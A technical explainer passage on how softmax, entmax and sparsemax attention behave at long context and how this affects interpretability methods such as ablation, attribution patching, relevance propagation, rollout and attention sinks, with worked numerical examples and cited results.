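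How soon a head's attention spreads out depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. With a δ of 5.69 and 4,000 tokens to attend to, a head can't give any token a weight above about 0.07. But δ varied from 0.09 to 32.74 across the heads of the larger model. At 32.74, the highest-scoring token could keep half the weight until the text had more than 10^14 tokens. Some heads can therefore stay concentrated at any text length in use, even though the theorem applies to them.

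The proof also assumes that the temperature is fixed and that distance can change a score only by a limited amount. ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers a score in proportion to the distance between two tokens, breaks the second assumption. The weights then shrink exponentially with distance, so the total weight on distant tokens can stay small however long the text is.

Veličković and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Lowering the temperature when the weights were too even helped only a little, raising accuracy to 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384. Part of the problem is that the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. Concentrating the weights cannot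 correct this error, and setting the temperature to zero can make it worse.

### When entmax stays concentrated

The gap at which alpha-entmax gives a leader all the weight, 2 for 1.5-entmax and 1 for sparsemax, is the same at any length. With the other scores equal, the leader's weights are:

| Gap | Number of tokens | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.505 |
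| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.00016 | 0.067 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.027 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.00027 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.015 | 1 | 1 |

Even below the required gap, the leading token's weight approaches ((α − 1)g)^(1/(α − 1)) rather than zero. For 1.5-entmax with a gap of 1, this limit is 0.25. The remaining 0.75 spreads evenly over all the other tokens, so the row has no zeros.

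Vasylenko and colleagues derive these results in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. They also show that k tokens tied for the highest score share all the weight once their gap over the next-highest score reaches k^(1 − α)/(α − 1). Under 1.5-entmax, four tied tokens need a gap of 1, while a single top token needs a gap of 2. Adding a token whose score is below the threshold leaves the existing entmax weights unchanged, whereas under softmax it lowers all of them.

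These theorems establish what entmax can do, but their results depend on the scores. If all scores are equal, entmax spreads its weight as evenly as softmax does. A longer text is also more likely to contain tokens that score almost as high as the right token, and these reduce the right token's weight.

Spreading can also make it hard for a model to distinguish one text from another. An earlier proof about softmax, which Vasylenko and colleagues build on, shows this for a text and the same text with its last token repeated once. As the text gets longer, the model's final vectors for the two versions become more alike.

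A simple case shows how sparsemax can avoid this. Let the last token have a score of 0.5 and all the others a score of 0. In a long text, sparsemax gives the last token about half the weight. If that token appears twice, the two copies together get all the weight, because sparsemax gives a token no weight once its gaps to higher-scoring tokens add up to 1, and every other token is now 0.5 behind two tokens. This difference remains at any length, so the head can still tell the two texts apart. This constructed case proves that sparse attention can preserve the distinction, but not that a trained model will.

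### Tests on longer inputs

Entmax can also become too sparse. If scores vary at random around an average, the gap between the highest and lowest tends to grow with the number of tokens, n, and fewer tokens score close enough to the highest to keep any weight. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore propose ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ before applying entmax. Here δ is a constant rather than the range of scores, and each head computes β and γ from the token that is attending. A negative γ makes the multiplier fall as n grows, which lets more tokens keep some weight.

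They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. In associative recall, the model sees a list of keys and values and must return the values for four keys. The other tasks are reversing, sorting and copying a sequence. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether they could find a passkey hidden in a longer text. One comparison was Scalable-Softmax, a dense method that multiplies scores by a factor based on log n. The results are percentages of correct answers:

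| Task | Times the training length | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | 1.5-entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | 256 | 80.2 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 99.0 |
| Associative recall | 1,024 | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Reverse | 4 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 | 96.4 |
| Sort | 2 | 0 | 0 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Copy | 64 | 85.5 | 95.8 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Passkey | 8 | 0.8 | 75.2 | 1.2 | 97.4 |

Exact zeros alone do not explain these results, since adjusting the scores to the length of the text matters at least as much as sparsity on some tasks. Plain entmax did much better than softmax at reversing and sorting, but worse at copying and, at 256 times the training length, at associative recall. On the passkey task it failed almost completely, while Scalable-Softmax, which adjusts for length but has no zeros, found 75.2% of the passkeys. In the copying model, every head learned a negative γ and so spread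 its attention more widely.

In predicting the text of scientific papers at 16,000 tokens, plain entmax had a perplexity of 10.07 and ASEntmax 10.01, against 12.71 for softmax. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. At the same length, ASEntmax also found nearly every passkey, but plain entmax found almost none, even though it predicted text better than softmax.

Position encoding made a large difference too. All the models in the table use ALiBi in half of their heads and no position encoding in the others. With the common rotary encoding, none of the four methods solved any associative-recall example at eight times the training length. The small models' scores are the best of several runs, with checkpoints chosen by performance on longer sequences. The paper's text gives 96.4% for a result that its table lists as 99.0%. Plain entmax also has the same four scores on the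 reversing and copying tasks, although the lengths differ, so one set may be a transcription error.

The largest-item task also separates the effect of exact zeros from the effect of concentrated attention. At 4,096 items, softmax trained at a temperature of 0.0004 reached 43.4%, compared with 36.8% for 1.5-entmax and 62.7% for ASEntmax at its best setting.

### What an exact zero rules out

If a head gives a token zero weight for a given input, the token has no direct path through that head to the attending position. Under entmax, removing that token from the row also leaves the other weights unchanged, whereas removing any token under softmax always raises the remaining weights, if only slightly.

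A zero attention weight guarantees that the head copies nothing from that token, but only for the current input. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the word "not" if it is present, and otherwise on the verb. In a sentence without "not", every word except the verb has zero weight, but replacing one of those words with "not" could change the output completely. The output therefore depends on those words not matching the query, even though the head copies nothing from them. A zero from a causal mask is a stronger guarantee, because no change to a later token can give it any weight.

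Some zeros also depend more on distance than on content. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that combining ALiBi with entmax sets a distance beyond which every weight is zero. If content scores differ by at most 10 and each step back lowers the score by 0.5, 1.5-entmax gives zero weight to any word more than 25 positions back, even if its content is the best possible match. With rotary encoding, weights can instead switch between zero and nonzero as the distance increases.

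### Indirect paths through several layers

A token that gets zero weight from a position in one head can still influence that position through another head or layer, as "key" did through "cabinets" in the earlier example. If each position attends to s others in each of L layers, and also keeps its own vector through the residual stream, up to (s + 1)^L paths lead back from one position to the input.

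The number of possible paths grows quickly with depth. With one head per layer and ten nonzero weights per row, each position can draw on ten others and itself, so three layers allow up to 11³ = 1,331 paths, enough to reach every token in a text of 1,000. With eight heads per layer that attend to different tokens, each position can draw on 80 others and itself, so two layers allow up to 81² = 6,561 paths. Every token can therefore affect the output even if each head has few nonzero weights per row. Real heads often attend to the same tokens, so they may reach far fewer.

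For softmax, the corresponding number of paths is on the order of n^L. Vasylenko and colleagues were interested in the difference because, during training, little of a gradient may reach any one distant token if it has to pass through very many paths with small weights. They trained eight-layer models to copy sequences of 256 tokens and found gradients up to six times as large with entmax as with softmax. Their path count treats the attention weights as constants, so it covers the information that heads move between tokens but not how one token affects another's attention scores.

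Exact zeros also allow a stronger conclusion about the whole network. If no chain of nonzero weights and residual connections leads from a word to the output position in any layer, hiding the word from every head leaves the output exactly as it was. This follows from the threshold, because every position that feeds the output gives the word zero weight, so removing it changes neither those positions' weights nor the vectors they receive. A softmax model never allows this conclusion for a permitted token, because every permitted token has a direct path in every head. Checking it in a sparse model requires tracing the maps of all heads and layers.

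Multiplying the weights through the layers can also reveal a pattern that no single layer shows. In a causal softmax model with only attention layers and no position encoding, the combined weight eventually concentrates on the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so weight that reaches it never leaves, and every later token adds a little more in each layer. With entmax, the weight need not concentrate there if zeros block every route to the first token.

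### Different weights can give the same output

Even within one head, the output does not determine the weights. Take three tokens whose value vectors have only one entry, with values of 0, 1 and 2. All of these rows give an output of 1:

| Weights | Token with value 0 | Token with value 1 | Token with value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sparse, middle token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparse, outer tokens | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

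No token has nonzero weight in both sparse rows. A reader would conclude from the first row that only the middle token mattered, and from the second that every token except the middle one did.

Brunner and colleagues proved that, for long inputs, different attention weights can produce the same output. Let d be the number of entries in a value vector. Keeping the output the same imposes at most d conditions on the weights, and keeping their sum at one imposes another. With n tokens there are n weights, so when n is greater than d + 1, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. In BERT, d is 64, so for a text of 128 tokens there are at least 63 such ways.

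The new weights must also be non-negative. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them non-negative, and infinitely many other rows give the same output. This step of the proof can fail for sparse weights, because a weight of zero cannot decrease. In the example, a row that puts all its weight on the token with value 2 is unique, since no mixture of 0 and 1 gives 2. The row that puts all its weight on the middle token is not unique, since equal weights on the other two tokens give the same output. Sparse weights are therefore often less ambiguous than dense ones, but how much less depends on the value vectors.

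Brunner and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by defining effective attention, which is what remains of a row of weights after removing the part that has no effect on the output. In the example, all three rows have the same effective attention, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. These numbers still give an output of 1, although they add up to 0.6. Effective attention can also include negative numbers. In BERT, it matched the ordinary weights for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, but the correlation fell as texts got longer. It also removed the peak on the separator token in the middle layers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another projection that gives each output a unique set of weights and keeps them on the simplex.

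*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues' non-uniqueness argument covers only the second half of the computation, the weighted sum. In the first half, the network computes the weights from queries and keys, which produces just one row for a given input. The length of the key vectors limits which rows of scores a head can produce, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. The paper suggests shorter keys, or longer value vectors, to make the weights easier to identify.

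### A short list for every softmax output

Non-uniqueness also matters for sparse attention, because at most d + 1 nonzero weights can exactly reproduce a softmax head's output, where d is the dimension of the value vectors. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem and is not a result of Brunner and colleagues. By that theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points, and a softmax head's output is a weighted average of value vectors.

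The method changes the weights along a direction that does not affect the output until one weight reaches zero, drops that token, and repeats until at most d + 1 tokens remain. In a head with d = 64, this reduces a row of 10,000 positive weights to at most 65. Starting with a different direction can leave a different list of tokens, as with the middle and outer tokens in the example.

The theorem does not imply that sparsemax or entmax would find any of these lists. They choose tokens by score, without using the value vectors, and may produce a different output. Each list also applies to only one head at one position, and the next position may need a different list. But the theorem does show that a short list of tokens can account for an output exactly without being the list the model used.

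### Reading a map as the reason for an output

A dense map shows that every permitted token contributed something to the head's output, but the head could have produced the same output without many of them. A sparse map shows a set of tokens that was enough to produce the output, but other sets might also have been enough. Neither map can show that the output required the tokens with the largest weights.

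The weights are still facts about the computation, and changing a value vector reveals them. In the example, all three rows of weights originally give an output of 1. If the middle token's value rises from 1 to 1.3 while the weights stay fixed, the dense row gives 1.15, the row with only the middle token gives 1.3, and the row with only the outer tokens still gives 1. Effective attention, calculated from the original values, predicts 1.06, which is wrong for all three. It identifies which part of the weights affected the original output, but not how the output would change with a different value.

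An attention weight measures only how much the head's output would change if one value vector changed and all the weights stayed the same. In a real model, changing a word also changes keys, queries and the outputs of later layers, and the weights rarely stay the same.

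## What gradients, ablations and tracing measure under each normaliser

Researchers usually test whether a token matters to an attention head by changing its score or its weight and recording how the output responds. If they change the score, the normaliser recomputes the whole row of weights, and softmax, entmax and sparsemax can lead to different conclusions about the same token. If they change the weight, they leave the other weights alone.

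### Deleting a token before or after normalisation

Consider again the tokens A, B, C and D, with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −1.0. Deleting B before normalisation means setting its score to minus infinity, as a causal mask does for later tokens. Deleting it after normalisation means setting its weight to zero. The weights of A, B, C and D are then:

| Deletion | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
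|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549, 0.333, 0.091, 0.027 | 0.674, 0.326, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| B, before | 0.823, –, 0.136, 0.041 | 0.991, –, 0.009, 0 | 1, –, 0, 0 |
| B, after | 0.549, 0, 0.091, 0.027 | 0.674, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0, 0, 0 |
| C, before | 0.604, 0.366, –, 0.030 | 0.674, 0.326, –, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, –, 0 |
| C, after | 0.549, 0.333, 0, 0.027 | 0.674, 0.326, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 |

When B is deleted, softmax divides B's weight among A, C and D in proportion to their existing weights, and sparsemax gives it all to A. Under 1.5-entmax, the deletion lowers the threshold for the halved scores from 0.179 to 0.005, so C enters the support because its halved score of 0.1 is now above the threshold. C's new weight shows where the head would attend without B, but the head gave C no weight while B was present.

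Sparsemax and entmax give zero weight to tokens outside their support. Deleting such a token before normalisation leaves the other weights unchanged, so it has the same effect as deleting it after normalisation. Softmax gives every token a nonzero weight, so deleting any token before normalisation redistributes its weight among the others. The same happens under sparsemax and entmax when the deleted token is inside the support. In these cases, deletion before normalisation measures the effect of the redistribution as well as the loss of the token, while deletion after normalisation measures only the loss.

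Deleting token B after normalisation subtracts B's weight times its value vector from the head's output, which measures how much that vector contributed with the other weights held fixed. The remaining weights then add up to less than one. This never happens in a model whose normaliser keeps the weights on the simplex, so later layers receive an input unlike any they had in training.

Deletion before normalisation measures what the head would produce if it could not attend to the token. Under softmax, it changes the output by

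p_B(r − v_B)

where p_B is B's weight, v_B is its value vector and r is the output that the remaining tokens give. If r equals v_B, the deletion has no effect, however large B's weight was. Sparse normalisers don't follow this formula exactly, because they don't increase the remaining weights in proportion, but they compensate in a similar way. Suppose that A and B both have a value of 1, while C and D have a value of 0:

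| Head output | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0.882 | 1 | 1 |
| B deleted after normalisation | 0.549 | 0.674 | 0.75 |
| B deleted before normalisation | 0.823 | 0.991 | 1 |
| A and B deleted before normalisation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this compensation attention self-repair. They compare it to a firing squad in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner. Stopping one soldier doesn't prevent the death, so the soldiers' effect shows only when both are stopped. In the example, the compensation is complete under sparsemax, because A takes all of B's weight, and nearly complete under 1.5-entmax, where C receives a weight of only 0.009.

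Self-repair also affects measures of feature importance for whole models. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) computes leave-one-out importance by masking one token at a time and recording the change in the prediction. The mask acts before normalisation in every head, so the score includes all of the model's compensation for the missing token. If two words carry the same information, each can have a leave-one-out score near zero even though the model depends on having one of them.

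### Gradients through a score

The Jacobians given earlier determine how a small change in a score passes through the normaliser. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the model's output changes with token i's weight. The rate at which it changes with token i's score is then

sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

For softmax, sᵢ is the token's weight. For sparsemax, it is 1 inside the support and 0 outside. For 1.5-entmax, it is the square root of the weight. The average ḡ weights each token in proportion to its s. A token's score gradient can therefore be zero either because the token is outside the support or because its effect equals the average.

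Self-repair produces gradients of the latter kind. Edin and colleagues prove that, under softmax, score gradients become small when all the tokens with substantial weights have the same effect on the output. In the example, where A and B both have a value of 1, the gradient of the head's output is 1 with respect to A's weight, with the other weights held fixed, but only 0.065 with respect to A's score. Under 1.5-entmax and sparsemax, the gradients for all four scores are exactly zero. A map of these gradients would be blank, even though deleting A and B together would reduce the head's output from 1 to 0.

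Edin and colleagues correct for this by computing the gradients as if the softmax had a higher temperature, which spreads weight to tokens with different values. They developed and tested the method for softmax. A similar correction for sparsemax would need a temperature high enough to change the support. In the example, C would have no gradient until the temperature exceeded 3.1, the sum of the gaps between C's score and the two higher ones.

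The zero gradient of a token outside the support is correct for some changes and misleading for others. Lowering C's score or deleting C leaves the sparsemax weights exactly as they were, so a gradient of zero is right however large the change. Raising the score is different, because a large enough rise brings C into the support. If C's score rises by 2, from 0.2 to 2.2, C's weight changes as follows:

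| Normaliser | Change predicted from the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.165 | 0.334 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0 | 0.502 |
| Sparsemax | 0 | 0.6 |

Such large changes are common in activation patching, which may replace C's key with the key from another prompt. Patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. A model with 70 billion parameters reading 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neurons to patch, counting each neuron separately at each position (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

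Kramár and colleagues found that gradient-based estimates miss many important queries and keys even under softmax. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and one token's score is 10 below the other's. Its weight is about 0.00005, and the gradient of that weight with respect to the score is about the same. Based on that gradient, raising the score by 12 should add about 0.0005 to the weight, but it actually adds 0.88. The softmax gradient is therefore no more useful here than a gradient of exactly zero.

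Their solution is to recompute the attention weights with the new query or key, and to use gradients only for the rest of the network. In a 12-billion-parameter model, this greatly reduced the number of important components that the estimates missed, and it takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The same method should work for sparse heads. The gradient with respect to C's *weight* can be nonzero even when the weight is zero, because it depends on C's value vector and on the later layers. Recomputing the sparsemax weights would therefore capture the full increase of 0.6.

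Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the later layers rather than from the component itself. They measured curvature (how fast a gradient changes) in three families of models. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. But the comparison used neurons in feed-forward layers, so it doesn't show that the normaliser is a minor source of error for queries and keys, which feed directly into it.

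Their correction adds a curvature term and can divide a large change into steps. Its error bound assumes that curvature changes gradually, which is true of softmax but not of sparsemax at the point where a token enters the support. For C, the gradient and curvature are zero at the start, so a single step corrects nothing. Dividing the rise of 2 into four steps gives an estimated change in weight of 0.33, and ten steps give 0.5, compared with the actual 0.6.

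### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the model's output score among the parts of the last layer that produced it, then divides each share among the parts of the layer before, and so on back to the input tokens. At an attention head, LRP needs a rule for dividing each share between the value vectors and the attention weights.

You et al. compare two rules for propagating relevance through attention. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the value vectors and the weights, then passes the weights' half back through softmax to the queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives AttnLRP's softmax rule by multiplying each score by its gradient.

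By this derivation, a token outside the support of sparsemax would get no relevance through its score, because its score gradient is zero, and none through its value vector, because its weight is zero. The two rules could then disagree only about tokens in the support. Sparsity does not solve another problem with this rule, which is that adding 1 to every score would change the relevance even though it leaves the weights of softmax and sparsemax unchanged. The relevance of a token with a score of 0.2 and a nonzero gradient would be multiplied by six.

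You and colleagues tested both rules on BERT models that classify the sentiment of reviews. On short texts, the average correlation with leave-one-out importance was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer texts, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.26 and 0.25. The short-text result supports treating the weights as constants, but Edin and colleagues object that this may discard crucial information about queries and keys. Leave-one-out importance cannot settle this disagreement, because deleting one token at a time hides the effect of redundant tokens. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP was slightly better on short texts and CP-LRP on longer ones.

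### Attention rollout

The methods so far start from the output or change part of the model. Attention rollout uses only the attention weights and combines them across layers. Abnar and Zuidema average the weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix W, mix it with the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream, and multiply the results through the layers:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Suppose that in the first of two layers, "cabinets" gives a weight of 0.8 to "key" and 0.2 to itself, and that the last position attends only to "cabinets" in both layers. The last position's rollout is 0.2 for "key", 0.55 for "cabinets" and 0.25 for itself. Rollout captures the indirect path from "key" through "cabinets", although the last position gives "key" zero weight in both layers.

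If "cabinets" also had zero weight on "key", the rollout for "key" would be exactly zero. A zero at the output position therefore means that hiding the word from every head leaves the output unchanged, as in the case described earlier. Under softmax, every permitted token has a positive rollout. Zeros in a sparse model's rollout are much more informative than zeros in one head's map, but they are also rarer, because a token that any head attends to has a positive weight in the average across heads.

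Positive rollout values are harder to interpret because rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and assumes that the residual stream always supplies exactly half of each vector. On the singular-or-plural task, rollout's rank correlation with the effect of removing each word rose from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.71 in the sixth, where the correlation for raw attention weights was 0.29. But for a sentiment model, Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout's correlation with input gradients was at most 0.13. In You and colleagues' tests, its correlation with leave-one-out importance was 0.08 on short texts and 0.04 on longer ones.

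Rollout also gives the same map whichever output is being explained, since the attention weights do not depend on that choice. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) therefore combines relevance scores with gradients for each head, removes the negative contributions and propagates the result through the layers. This gives a separate map for each class, but the method again depends on gradients, some of which are zero under a sparse normaliser.

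In deep softmax models, rollout can become nearly identical for every position. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained transformers of various depths to predict a person's age from 72 metabolic measurements. They measured the largest difference between any two rows of the rollout, on a scale where 0 means all rows are identical and 1 means some pair has no overlap. It was 0.17 with three layers, 0.00076 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty, although the models' accuracy hardly changed.

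The difference between rows roughly halved with each added layer. Rollout's half-and-half mix would halve it exactly if all the tokens in a layer had the same attention weights, so the rows are similar partly because rollout assumes this mix.

Biccari and colleagues prove that every layer makes the rows more similar under softmax, and their proof requires every weight to be positive. Exact zeros remove that guarantee, but they can preserve the differences between positions only if those positions attend to different tokens. If a sparse model's tokens form two groups that never attend to each other, rows from different groups never overlap, however many layers there are. But if all the tokens attend to the same single token, their rows converge as fast as if every weight were equal.

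### Tracing information with fixed weights

Attribution graphs give more detail than rollout about what moves between positions, because they follow individual features. But they hold the attention weights fixed, so they can leave out the most important step. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traced the answer to "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token, which showed that the model copied the name but not why it copied from that token.

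Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add an explanation of the scores. Each score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the query's and the key's:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here W combines the head's query and key matrices. Writing each stream vector as a sum of features, a constant term and an error, then multiplying out the product, splits the score into terms, one for each pair of a query-side and a key-side component. A separate calculation gives each head's share of an edge in the graph. That share is proportional to the attention weight, so a head with a weight of zero has no share, even though its score can still be split into these terms.

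In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads had high scores for name tokens, especially the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the selected heads used them to compute scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required changing 3–10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the other heads' attention patterns were fixed, which suggests that later heads had been compensating for the change.

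Another case shows how much a graph with fixed weights can leave out. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In the graphs for the two questions, similar features on "banana" led to the answer, but through different heads. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another, and "banana" and "red" did the opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

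These interventions are better evidence than the list of feature pairs alone, but they come from case studies in one model. An explanation of what a head does on one prompt also may not predict what it does on others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found this for a head that attends between the two parts of a year.

Kamath and colleagues also note as a limitation that they explain each score separately, while an attention weight depends on how a key's score compares with the others. Suppose a query-side constant adds 1.2 to every token's score in the four-token example. A's score of 2.0 is then the sum of this 1.2 and 0.8 from a specific pair of features. The constant is the larger term, but removing it lowers all four scores equally and leaves the softmax, entmax and sparsemax weights unchanged. A scores highest because of the feature pair that contributes 0.8.

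Removing B also leaves the explanation of A's score unchanged, although A's softmax weight rises from 0.549 to 0.823. The method can explain B's score too, including any features that lower it, but researchers still have to find the important competitors by hand. ReLU and sigmoid attention avoid this problem when they convert each score into a weight separately.

Comparing scores explains the weights better than looking at each score alone. Under softmax, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. Under sparsemax, it equals the difference between the weights themselves, as long as both tokens are in the support. A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, and so is its weight (0.75 against 0.25). The feature pairs that account for the difference in scores therefore account for the difference in weights, in the same units. C's weight is zero because its score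 of 0.2 is 1.05 below the threshold of 1.25, which A's and B's scores determine. Explaining that zero therefore involves A's and B's scores as well as C's.

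## Why heads put weight on tokens they do not use

In many trained language models, most heads give a large share of their weight to the first token, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes a sink as a token that attracts far more weight than others and carries little information. In language models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. In BERT it is a marker such as the separator, and in image models it is a patch of plain background.

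The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one. A head that copies names, for example, must still distribute a total weight of one when the text contains no name. Spreading it evenly would add the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream, and that average is rarely zero. Suppose the head instead gives a weight of 0.95 to one token, called the sink, whose transformed value vector has length 0.05. The other tokens have vectors of length 1 and share the remaining weight of 0.05. The sink then adds a vector of length 0.0475 and the others add at most 0.05 together, so the head does almost nothing at this position, which is called a no-op.

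### Sinks in trained models

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. They were trying to save memory by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens, and found that the model failed badly once the first tokens were gone. Keeping those few tokens as well prevented the failure. Others had described the same pattern in 2019 as "null attention" or a "no-op", according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

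Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker. Among the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the marker's the shortest, so the head writes a large update after an apostrophe and a very small one otherwise. Guo and colleagues (2024) found a head in Meta's Llama 2-7B that puts nearly all its weight on the first token in Wikipedia prose but has varied attention patterns on computer code.

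How common sinks are depends on the measure. The sink rate is the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. By this measure, Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. *Softpick* (2025) reports 34.9% for a softmax model at the same threshold and 48.0% at 0.2. Su and colleagues cite a figure of 98% for heads in which the first token gets the largest weight, though that weight may still be small.

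*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) instead measures sink mass, the average share of attention weight on the first position. The average excludes the first query, which can attend only to itself. If every head gave the first token a weight of 0.29, the sink mass would be 0.29, but the sink rate at the usual threshold would be zero.

### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

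These observations show that heads use sinks as no-ops, but not that they have to. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that heads must use sinks this way for one simple task.

Each text in the task begins with a marker and contains one trigger token at a random position. All the tokens except the marker carry random numbers as content. At the trigger, the model must output the average content of the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero. The loss is the largest error at any position in any possible text.

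The theorem applies to models with one softmax layer. For any two small numbers ε and δ, there is a loss η small enough that every such model with a loss of at most η has a sink. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model gives the marker a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger.

The proof relies on the fact that the head has only one value matrix. To output zero while attending to ordinary tokens, the matrix would have to shrink their value vectors to almost nothing, but then the head couldn't return their content at the trigger. In more detail, for positions before the trigger:

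1. The marker can attend only to itself, and its target is zero. Its transformed value vector therefore has length at most η.
2. Suppose there is no sink, so that with some fixed probability an ordinary token keeps a weight of at least γ. Now take a shorter text in which that token follows the marker directly. The target there is still zero and the marker adds almost nothing, so the ordinary token's weight times its value vector must also be tiny.
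3. Adding tokens to a text can only lower the softmax weights of those already there. The limit from short texts therefore carries over to long ones, where it is at most 4η. Since the weight is at least γ, the value vector has length at most 4η/γ.
4. This happens for so many ordinary tokens that, for any content number one picks, two of them differ by a fixed amount in that number and agree in everything else.
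5. Put each of these two tokens between the marker and the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ. But the marker and the ordinary token contribute almost nothing, so both of the model's outputs are nearly multiples of the trigger's value vector. They cannot reproduce a difference in any other direction, which contradicts the assumption that the loss is small.

For positions after the trigger, Ran-Milo first shows that the trigger's value vector cannot be short, so those positions must give it very little weight. Moving the trigger to the end of the text then reduces the problem to the case already proved.

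The theorem for several layers is much weaker. It guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one position other than the trigger, with high probability over texts whose trigger is not at the second position. The proof requires only the second position, where attention can go only to the marker or to the position itself. The theorem also assumes that layers are applied one after another without the residual connections and feed-forward networks that real transformers have.

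ReLU attention solves the same task with no sink. In Ran-Milo's construction, the trigger's query gives a score of 1 to every token except the marker, and every other score is zero. Dividing by the number of tokens other than the marker gives the exact average at the trigger. At every other position, the weights and the output are zero.

The experiments used texts of 16 tokens. A softmax model with one head put nearly all its attention weight on the marker at every position except the trigger, with negligible variation across 1,000 test texts. The ReLU model was about as accurate but put almost no weight on the marker. In softmax models with two layers of two heads and added residual connections, every head formed a sink. With four layers of four heads, at least one head in each layer formed a sink, but one head in the last layer gave the marker almost no weight.

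These results show that a sink can be necessary, but not how many sinks in a large model are necessary. The task requires a head to output exactly zero in some places and detailed content elsewhere. The apostrophe head closely resembles this case, but a head that can write a small constant vector by default without doing harm is less constrained and may not need a sink.

### Why exact zeros do not remove the sink

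Unlike softmax, ReLU attention produces exact zeros, and its weights need not add up to one. Only the second difference matters here. In a footnote, Ran-Milo extends the analysis to any normaliser for which the weights in a row always add up to at least some fixed positive number and adding a key never raises the weight of an existing key.

Sparsemax and entmax meet both conditions. They meet the first because their weights add up to one, and the second because they subtract a threshold τ from the scaled scores.

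Adding a key never raises the weights on existing keys. If the threshold τ stayed the same, the existing weights would still add up to one and the new key would add zero or more. The threshold must therefore stay the same or rise to keep the total at one, and raising it can only lower the existing weights. For example, sparsemax assigns weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to scores of 2.0 and 1.5, with a threshold of 1.25. Adding a key with a score of 1.8 raises the threshold to 1.43 and lowers those weights to 0.57 and 0.07.

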